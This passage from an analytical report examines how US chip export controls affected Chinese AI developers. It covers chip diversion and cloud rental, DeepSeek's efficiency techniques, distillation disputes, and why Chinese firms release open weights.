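If Chinese output would grow at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement always leaves the United States further ahead. But if Chinese output grows quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under the transactional policy, as opponents of the controls expect, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under both policies, and the United States has given up its Chinese sales for no lasting gain. The choice between the policies therefore depends heavily on how much the controls speed up Chinese production.

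The evidence so far fits the first case better. Money and customers can't quickly replace the lithography machines and HBM that China lacks, and Chinese leaders seem determined to build the industry under either policy. Strict enforcement probably adds some urgency, but it would have to add a lot to cancel out its direct effect.

Which year's lead matters most depends on how fast AI progresses. Anthropic and others expect AI systems to start building better AI systems soon, and think the country that is ahead when that happens may stay ahead. For them the 2027 column matters most, and it shows a much larger lead under strict enforcement, whatever happens to Chinese production later. People who expect slower progress have more reason to care about 2030 and beyond, when Chinese factories could make more of a difference.

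Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is between the two scenarios, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation will keep Washington from committing to strict enforcement. Beijing would meanwhile keep pursuing self-reliance.

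## How have Chinese AI developers coped with scarce computing power?

Chinese AI developers have coped mostly by getting American chips despite export controls, and partly by needing fewer of them. Chips diverted into China and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of Chinese developers' computing power, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). DeepSeek and others have also greatly reduced the computing power needed to train and run models. But developers with plenty of chips work on efficiency too, so scarcity explains only part of this progress.

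The table gives estimates in H100 equivalents. The H20 and diversion figures come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and the rental range comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* For scale, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute at 2.7 to 2.8 million, including rented Western chips.

| How developers got US chips | Estimated size | What the estimate covers |
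|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | No reliable total | |
| Chips designed to fit the rules | 220,000 | H20 only, 2024 to April 2025 |
| Diversion into China | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 |
| Renting abroad | 670,000 to 9 million | What is possible, not a measurement |

### Buying early and buying what the rules allowed

High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls of October 2022. Larger companies stocked up on chips before the next round of controls. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024. Stockpiled chips quickly become outdated, though. An A100 does arithmetic about a third as fast as an H100, so High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s matched only about 3,200 H100s.

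Most of the chips in those orders were A800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded a limit on arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 and leaving its arithmetic speed unchanged. The H800 was an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. A slower link matters in training because thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can avoid much of the delay by having the chips calculate while they wait for data.

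In October 2023 BIS dropped its link-speed test and limited chips' arithmetic speed directly. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does arithmetic at only about 15 percent of the H100's speed, but its memory is faster. Generating answers for users (inference) depends heavily on memory speed, so the 220,000 in the table understates the H20s' value for this work. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before Washington banned their sale in April 2025. When Washington allowed sales again that summer, Beijing restricted imports.

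These chips were mainly Nvidia's adaptation to the controls, and for a time they mattered more than Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024. That year, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips.

### Diversion through third countries

Other chips reach China illegally through companies in other countries. Grunewald writes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known firm orders and receives far more AI chips than its business seems to need.

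Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised this to about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two results gave an estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power.

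The biggest uncertainty is what share of chip diversion becomes known. Epoch AI's best guess is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. Before any discount for false allegations, 300,000 known diverted chips would imply a total of 375,000 if 80 percent of diversion becomes known, and 3 million if 10 percent does.

The alleged total also depends heavily on two cases, which together make up almost nine-tenths of it. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the allegations come to about 170,000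 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't rely on prosecutors or journalists. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This gap isn't proof, because countries record trade differently. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the product. They put more weight on price, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

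Nanos and colleagues also report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be the equivalent of around a million H100s, or more if many of the chips are newer. This is higher than Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range, and it covers a period most of a year longer. The power figure is based partly on private data, so outsiders can't fully check it.

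Licensed sales of the H200 have been small by comparison. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of these chips have entered mainland China since Washington agreed to allow the sales.

### Renting abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a chip could still use one over a network. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Megaspeed and similar companies bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

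Cloud providers don't disclose how much computing power their Chinese customers use, so nobody has published a reliable figure. The top of the range in the table, 9 million H100 equivalents, is almost certainly far too high, because it is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power. Some of the renting would have happened even without export controls, because Chinese companies with customers abroad want data centers near those customers, as American companies do.

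On November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the data center will supply a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center abroad that takes on such customers later also needs a license. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, or risk losing future chip supplies.

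The rule controls the chips and makes permission depend on who will use them. Some news summaries describe it, less exactly, as treating remote access as an export. Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without abandoning it.

"A lot of computing power" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

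$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}.$$

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which score the same as H100s. With only 760 H800s, the training would have taken about five months instead of two. The rule therefore allows a developer that can wait to repeat a large 2024 training run, but training a much bigger model would be very slow.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. American companies' data centers in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS has said it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

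Chinese companies can still use American chips in several ways. The limit applies to one data center, or to several that work as a unit, so smaller rentals need no license. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. BIS will consider license applications case by case, without presuming refusal, so a later administration could approve many of them. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies may also build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

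The US government could have foreseen this adaptation, since BIS had stated its position on cloud computing in writing 13 years before the first broad chip controls. Closing the gap took another four years, partly because officials disagreed. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although BIS normally drafts such rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of blocking action for months, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

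Four days after the rule took effect, BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They include Megaspeed, several companies related to it, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies as an Alibaba subsidiary. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had happened. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. The listing probably had little effect on Megaspeed's supply of new chips, because Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

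The rule's first effects went beyond China. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for some data centers on hold. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). It thinks Chinese developers may move their training to China while running finished models abroad. DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot now have more money than computing power to spend it on, according to Leong's *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (2026).

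### How DeepSeek economizes

DeepSeek described most of its methods in two reports from 2024, on its V2 and V3 models. They save arithmetic, memory or both.

The first method is mixture of experts. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every weight to process every token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. In most of its layers, a small component called a router scores 256 groups of weights, known as experts, and picks the eight that score highest for that token. The layer then adds up the outputs of those eight and of a ninth expert that processes every token. If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the chips holding them would fall behind, so during training DeepSeek lowered the scores of busy experts and raised those of idle ones.

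DeepSeek reports that training V2 cost 42.5 percent less per token than training its earlier dense model, and that V2 performed better. This comparison is a more useful measure of efficiency than the share of weights a model uses at a time. V3 uses about one-eighteenth of its weights at a time, but a dense model with the same 671 billion weights would probably be better, so V3 isn't necessarily eighteen times as efficient.

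The second method compresses the memory a model needs during a conversation. To write each new token, the model refers back to all the earlier ones through many attention heads, each of which detects different connections. For every earlier token, each head normally stores a key, which helps determine the token's relevance, and a value, which holds its content. Each conversation needs its own store, so memory often limits how many people a chip can serve at once.

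V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and every key or value consists of 128 numbers. Storing them all would take $2 \times 128 \times 128 = 32{,}768$ numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek instead stores one list of 512 numbers, from which the model can work out the keys and values for all the heads, plus 64 numbers that record word order. At two bytes per number, each token then takes up

$$61 \times (512 + 64) \times 2 = 70{,}272 \text{ bytes}.$$

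For one user with a conversation of 32,000 tokens, the difference is large:

| Design | Memory per token | Memory for one user |
|---|---|---|
| V3 with ordinary attention | 4.0 MB | 128 GB |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 16.5 GB |
| V3 as built | 70 KB | 2.2 GB |

An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so with ordinary attention this store alone would take more than one chip per user. But few developers still built large models that way. In Llama and many other models, several heads share the same keys and values, a method that Google researchers published in 2023. Compared with that method, DeepSeek's design shrinks the store by a factor of about seven.

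The third method is training with 8-bit numbers, where most developers used 16-bit numbers. An H800 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, and the numbers take up half the space. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. If a long list contains one very large number, a scale that fits that number will round many of the small ones to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so an unusually large number reduces precision only in its own block. It also added up results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error from 16-bit training.

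With these methods, V3's training took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 did better on most of DeepSeek's tests. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because Meta had chosen a dense design to keep training stable. The well-known figure of $5.6 million is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for those hours. It leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and salaries.

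DeepSeek's later work has concentrated on long conversations. V3.2, from December 2025, uses a quick first pass to select about 2,000 earlier tokens and gives full attention only to those. The V4 models of April 2026 also merge neighboring tokens in memory. DeepSeek reports that with a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs a tenth as much memory for keys and values as V3.2, and about a quarter as much arithmetic for each new token.

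### Did scarcity cause these advances?

The main ideas are older than the controls. Google researchers used mixtures of experts for language in 2017 and had built one with more than a trillion weights by 2021. Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed a standard for 8-bit numbers in September 2022, a month before the first broad chip controls. Efficiency was also improving quickly across the field. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

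Mistral, a small French company, is a rough comparison. It was also short of computing power, but export controls didn't stop it from buying any chip it could afford. It released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, five months before DeepSeek-V2. A tight budget can evidently push a developer toward efficient designs, as an export control can. Large American companies also have a strong reason to economize, since they pay to run their models for hundreds of millions of users.

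V3's engineering is the best evidence that the controls mattered. The model's experts sit on many different chips, so tokens constantly have to travel between them. The link between chips was the one thing Nvidia had slowed down in the H800. DeepSeek let each token visit at most four servers, reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, and scheduled the transfers to happen during calculations. DeepSeek's engineers wrote in a 2025 paper on V3's hardware that they had avoided one common way of splitting a model across chips because the H800's link was too slow for it. A developer with ordinary H100s would have had much less reason to do this work.

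DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. Scarcity probably made efficiency a higher priority at DeepSeek and determined some of its engineering, but the broader methods would have spread without it.

These methods also do less to close the gap with American developers than V3's low cost suggests. DeepSeek published them, so a company with ten times as many chips can use them too. If both sides double their efficiency, the one with more chips keeps the same proportional lead.

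### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from computing power that someone else has already used. DeepSeek showed how much this can help in its 2025 report on R1, a model that reasons step by step. It trained a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had helped to solve, and the small model scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, it scored 47 percent and needed far more computing power. DeepSeek was distilling its own model in that case, but the dispute is about Chinese developers distilling American ones.

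On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

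According to Reuters, one US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. An official who wants to defend the chip controls has a reason to blame distillation for Chinese progress, and people close to the developers have a reason to play it down.

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, an interested party. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to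 replace a model's basic training, but it could matter considerably in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason, write code or use tools, because a small number of good examples has a large effect there.

Anthropic responded by building software to detect distillation in its traffic, sharing signs of it with other companies, and tightening checks on the kinds of accounts the developers had used. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but a company that sells answers to the public can't easily stop customers from training models on them.

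Chip controls are only part of the reason for distillation. Any developer that is behind can save money by training on a better model's answers, however many chips it has. A chip shortage makes distillation more valuable, especially for reasoning, where the alternative is having a model attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results.

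## Did chip controls lead Chinese developers to release open weights?

Chip controls were probably a minor reason why Chinese AI developers publish their models' weights. The Chinese government was promoting open-source AI five years before the first broad controls, and some American and European developers published weights although they faced no chip controls. Scarce computing power made open release more attractive, because a company that gives its model away doesn't have to run it for every user. But the biggest shift toward open release came in 2025, after DeepSeek showed how much attention a free model could attract.

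People who think the controls backfired often combine three claims: that the controls made Chinese models better for their cost, that they led companies to publish the weights, and that they gained Chinese AI many users abroad. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company can build an efficient model and keep it closed, and people abroad may use a closed model if it is cheap.

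### Better models for the money

Chinese models are cheap to use. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on a widely used index of model ability, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The comparison comes from *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

A low price doesn't prove that a model is cheap to build or run. Luong notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, that Beijing subsidizes access to models, and that some provinces have offered to cut data centers' power bills by up to half. Open release also lowers prices, because any cloud company can run the same model and undercut its developer.

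Training compute is a better measure of efficiency. Alibaba's largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, took about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, while Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or 33 times as many. Chinese developers get good results with much less computing power, though some of this efficiency comes from distilling American models.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* reports that Chinese researchers' output of papers on compute-saving methods rose relative to that of American researchers after 2022. But it counts these papers rather than their share of all AI research. Chinese AI research was growing faster overall, so the gap could have widened even if Chinese researchers' interests hadn't changed. DeepSeek's work to get around the H800's slow links is stronger evidence that the controls encouraged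 efficiency. The controls probably made Chinese models somewhat better for their cost, but it is unclear by how much, since developers everywhere were becoming more efficient.

### How scarcity could favor open release

An AI developer needs chips both to train its next model and to run its current one for customers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that Chinese start-ups struggle to do both with their limited access to chips. If they publish a model's weights, others can run it on their own hardware.

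In February 2025, soon after releasing its open-weight R1 model, DeepSeek stopped letting business customers add credit to their accounts because it was short of servers. Microsoft and Amazon were already offering R1 from their own data centers, so DeepSeek gained users it could not have served itself, though it earned nothing from them.

The extra hardware mostly belongs to cloud companies and large businesses, because few individuals can run the biggest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at only four bits per weight, they take up

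$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \text{ terabytes},$$

which would fill the memory of 18 H100s before the model had processed a single word.

Open release also helps latecomers win trust and recruit staff. A foreign bank that won't send its data to a Chinese server may still run a Chinese model on its own machines. Luong points out that popular open models have helped new companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax attract engineers, investors and customers. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong.

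A free model can also create demand for other Chinese products. People who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may later rent computers from Alibaba's cloud business. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, open weights also give Chinese chipmakers a known model to design for. If Huawei's engineers can study a popular model in detail, they can make it run well on Huawei's chips, which gives customers less reason to insist on Nvidia's.

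These last two motives don't depend on chip controls. A latecomer in any country needs publicity, and any cloud company benefits when people run more models. But the controls may strengthen both motives by keeping Chinese developers behind and giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power has left China about two years behind the United States. They describe China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to such constraints.

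Money is another possible cause of the shortage. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that put 2025 capital spending on AI at more than $350 billion for four American companies and less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Bank of America estimated $98 billion for China. The controls may have caused part of the spending gap by keeping Chinese companies from buying the chips they wanted.

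In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) add motives more related to rivalry. Open models bring China prestige and influence, and they make it harder for American companies to charge high prices for closed ones. Webster suggests that Chinese leaders may enjoy undercutting those companies in response to the chip controls. If so, the controls helped cause open release by giving Beijing a grievance, even where developers had enough chips.

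### Open models before October 2022

Chinese researchers were publishing large language models before the first broad chip controls. Tsinghua University and a Beijing research institute released one called CPM in 2020. Huawei and its partners published versions of their PanGu-α model in 2021. In August 2022, a Tsinghua group working with Zhipu (now called Z.ai) released GLM-130B. By the end of 2022, less than three months after the controls, Epoch AI's database listed 32 open Chinese models, according to Luong. That count includes some models that don't work with language.

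Much of this early work came from universities, where researchers routinely publish their results. It therefore shows that open release was already normal in Chinese AI research, but not that start-ups would later give away expensive commercial products.

Government support for open source is older still. In the early 2000s, the Chinese Academy of Sciences started a state-funded project to replace Microsoft Windows with Red Flag Linux, an open-source system. China's 2017 plan for AI called for open-source platforms, but large language models didn't exist then, and officials had in mind the sharing of software and research in general. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness", which President Xi used in July 2026, to that plan. The 2021 five-year plan also backed open source.

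But some of the support for open source before 2022 may have been a response to earlier US restrictions. In 2019 the US put Huawei on the Entity List, and the company lost access to parts of Google's Android system. The next year Chinese companies and state-linked bodies set up a foundation for open-source software, and Huawei contributed the code for OpenHarmony, an open alternative to Android. Open-source software appeals to a government that fears being cut off, because no foreign company can withdraw a copy that users already have. So US technology restrictions as a whole may have strengthened Beijing's preference for open source, even though the chip controls came too late to create it.

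The timing makes it hard to separate the controls' effect from ChatGPT's. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2022 controls and the launch of ChatGPT the next month as twin shocks to Chinese developers. Many Chinese companies wanted to build something like ChatGPT quickly, and the easiest way was to start from Llama, the model whose weights Meta began releasing in February 2023. Developers who build on someone else's open model already have a practice of openness to follow, and they have less to keep secret.

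Open release also became more common worldwide. Developers published 65.7 percent of new foundation models openly in 2023, up from 44.4 percent in 2022, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. From 2022 to 2025, the number of open Chinese models grew about tenfold, from 32 to 337, while the American number grew from 213 to 622. American developers still added more open models, 409 to China's 305. A Chinese government briefing gave a much higher count of 1,509 Chinese open models in July 2025. Some counts treat every modified version as a new model, which may explain the difference.

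### Which companies publish their weights?

If scarcity drives open release, companies with few chips should publish more than companies with many. The table compares developers inside and outside China.

| Developer | Computing power | Under US chip controls? | What it has done with its main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Large for China | Yes | Kept them closed, but published some smaller ones |
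| Alibaba | Large for China | Yes | Published many since 2023, but kept Qwen3-Max closed |
| Baidu | Large for China | Yes | Kept them closed until mid-2025 |
| DeepSeek | Small | Yes | Published them from its first release in 2023 |
| Moonshot | Small | Yes | Kept them closed until 2025, then published them |
| Z.ai | Small | Yes | Published some early, kept larger ones closed, and returned to open release in 2025 |
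| Meta | Very large | No | Published Llama from 2023, then began moving toward closed models |
| Mistral | Small | No | Published some and sold access to others |

ByteDance and the three start-ups fit the scarcity explanation, at least from 2025. Alibaba doesn't, because it had more chips than most of its Chinese rivals and still became the most prolific publisher of open models. Its cloud business is a better explanation. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that people who use its open models need computing power to run them, which Alibaba sells. ByteDance makes most of its money from apps that already have hundreds of millions of users, so it has less to gain from giving its best models away.

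Moonshot was just as subject to the controls in 2023 and 2024 as in 2025, yet it kept its main models closed for the first two years. So did Baidu, whose chief executive, Robin Li, argued publicly in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. Both companies began releasing the weights of their main models after R1 came out in January 2025. They had been under the chip controls for more than two years, so the controls can't easily explain why both switched within months of each other.

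Companies also publish weights when they face no chip controls, as Meta and Mistral did. Meta had huge numbers of Nvidia chips, made its money from advertising and had no cloud business to protect. Mistral was a small latecomer that needed customers to notice it, much like Moonshot. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter published by Nvidia, a group of American companies argues for open weights on the grounds that customers want control of their own data and don't want to depend on a single supplier. Nvidia has an interest in open weights because it sells chips to the people who run the models.

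The comparison with America also doesn't isolate the effect of chip scarcity. The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models closed, while the leading Chinese start-ups mostly publish theirs. Chip scarcity may be part of the reason, but the American companies also have a long lead to protect and many customers who pay high prices, and the Chinese start-ups have neither.

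### What the founders say

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng complained about the chip bans in a 2024 interview, but he gave other reasons for publishing the company's models. He thought that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology is changing fast, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. He called open source more a matter of culture than of business.

In early 2024 Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a company with a leading model would probably be unwise to open it, and that companies that had fallen behind were more likely to do so. A year later Moonshot was publishing its own models. Baidu's Robin Li told investors in February 2025 that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much open release could help adoption.

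None of the three said they published weights because they lacked the chips to serve customers. That is some evidence against the scarcity explanation, but founders have reasons not to admit a shortage. A start-up that says it can't serve its customers will worry investors, and talking about culture and sharing is much better for recruitment. The statements are most useful as evidence that the companies watched and copied each other.

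### A test based on GitHub

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* comes closest to a statistical test of the link between US controls and open AI in China. Around four US policy dates, weekly copies of a typical language-model repository on GitHub rose by 0.143 in activity the study classifies as Chinese and by 0.012 in activity it classifies as American. The difference was largest around the export controls that restricted computing power.

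The study has no data on where the programmers were, so it estimates their location from the time of day. It counts activity from midnight to just before 6 p.m. as Chinese and activity in the remaining six hours as American. If these times are in UTC, the standard for GitHub's public records, the hours counted as Chinese include the whole working day in India and most of Europe, as well as the morning in New York. An even rise around the world would look three times as large in the Chinese figures because they cover three times as many hours. The reported Chinese rise is twelve times as large as the American one, so the longer period doesn't explain all of the difference. But programmers in Europe or India could have contributed to the rest.

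The study's dates are also a problem. One of the four is the signing of the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidized American chipmaking. Another is December 2, 2024, less than four weeks before DeepSeek released V3. The release fell within the five weeks that the study examined on either side of that date, and programmers would have rushed to copy V3 whatever the US government had done that month.

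Most importantly, copying a repository is different from publishing a model. The study suggests that programmers became more interested in open AI around these dates, which might encourage companies to publish models, but it can't show that any company did so because of the controls.

### What happened when the supply of chips changed?

A change in chip supply could be a better test. If companies publish weights because they lack chips, they should publish more when chips are scarcer and less when they are easier to get.

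The US government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Alibaba published the weights of its Qwen3 models less than two weeks later. The ban can't have been the reason for that release, because a model takes months to train and prepare. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 that July, a few days before news that H20 sales could resume. Z.ai and DeepSeek kept publishing weights after that, while Alibaba kept its larger Qwen3-Max closed in September. Chinese companies continued to publish the weights of major models in 2026, after the US government had begun to consider allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

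These events don't show that companies responded to changes in chip supply, but they are a weak test because supply never improved much. Beijing restricted H20 imports, and few H200s have reached mainland China. A Chinese developer that had as many chips as it wanted and still released the weights of its best models would be much better evidence against the scarcity explanation.

The controls therefore probably contributed somewhat to start-ups' decisions to release open weights, mainly by making it harder for them to serve customers and catch up with American companies. They explain much less of Alibaba's open releases. Without the controls, many Chinese companies would still have been latecomers in a market where Meta was giving away good models, and the government would still have favored open source. Most of these companies would probably have published weights anyway, although perhaps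 for fewer of their best models.

### How widely do people abroad use Chinese models?

Chinese models are now among the most popular open models, but their estimated share of AI use depends heavily on the measure.

| What someone counted | Chinese share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, by the company's own count | 41% | One year, reported in 2026 |
| Downloads from Hugging Face, in a study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face | 17%, against 16% for American models | Year to August 2025 |
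| Ten most downloaded large models on Hugging Face | 7 of 10 | November–December 2025 |
| Text processed through OpenRouter | 13% on average, and nearly 30% in some weeks | Year to November 2025 |
| Visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese chatbots | About 7% | August 2025 |

Hugging Face is an American website where developers share models. The gap between its 41 percent and the study's 17 percent is probably due partly to the different periods covered and partly to different rules for counting versions modified by independent developers. If a programmer in Brazil adapts a Qwen model and uploads the result, it might count as Chinese under one set of rules but not another.

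Downloads also don't measure use very well. One company may download a model once and run it for a million customers, while an automated system may download the same model every time it starts. In late 2025 the most downloaded large model on Hugging Face was a ByteDance model that writes descriptions of videos. Luong takes this as evidence that open models help companies develop specialized products. But a few automated systems may account for many of the downloads, since describing videos seems unlikely to be the most popular use of large models.

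Counts of modified models have a similar problem. Developers have uploaded more than 100,000 versions of Qwen to Hugging Face, more than of any other model family. These include compressed copies, small add-ons and mixtures of other versions, and nobody knows how many people use. Hugging Face is restricted in China, where developers can use Alibaba's ModelScope instead. Hugging Face downloads therefore probably understate total use of Chinese models, though the restriction makes them a better guide to use abroad.

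OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, measures actual use by counting how much text each model processes. Chinese models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax were leading its rankings by March 2026, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models and prices. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and OpenRouter's rankings leave out that traffic, along with models that people run on their own machines.

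American companies are far ahead among ordinary chatbot users. American models received 93 percent of visits to chatbot websites in August 2025, according to a RAND study that Luong cites. In December ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. These figures leave out businesses that use a Chinese model inside their own products, such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service.

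Luong also quotes a rough estimate from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Martin Casado, the investor who made the estimate, later explained that he meant 80 percent of the start-ups that use open models, which he put at 20 to 30 percent of the total. That would mean 16 to 24 percent of start-ups build on Chinese models. The estimate covers only companies that sought funding from his firm.

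Academic use is easier to count because researchers usually name the models they use. Chinese and American researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. American patents hardly mention Qwen or DeepSeek. The study suggests that legal and political worries may keep companies from naming Chinese models. Delay could be another reason. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its first filing, so many applications from the period after R1 were not yet public when the study came out in June 2026. Delay explains the scarcity of Qwen mentions less well, because Alibaba had been releasing those models since 2023.

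Governments use open models too. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, reports on an index of national AI projects outside the United States and China. Of 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they worked, 19 started from an existing open model and 4 others did so in part. The index shows the demand for open weights, but the published totals don't separate Chinese models from American or European ones.

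It is uncertain whether this popularity will bring China lasting influence. An article in Lawfare compares open weights to the cheap telecom equipment that Chinese companies used to enter African markets, where customers then depended on them for years. The comparison is limited because replacing a country's telephone network is slow and expensive, while a company that runs Qwen on its own servers can often switch to another open model in weeks. Dependence is more likely if the customer also rents Chinese cloud computers or buys Chinese chips.

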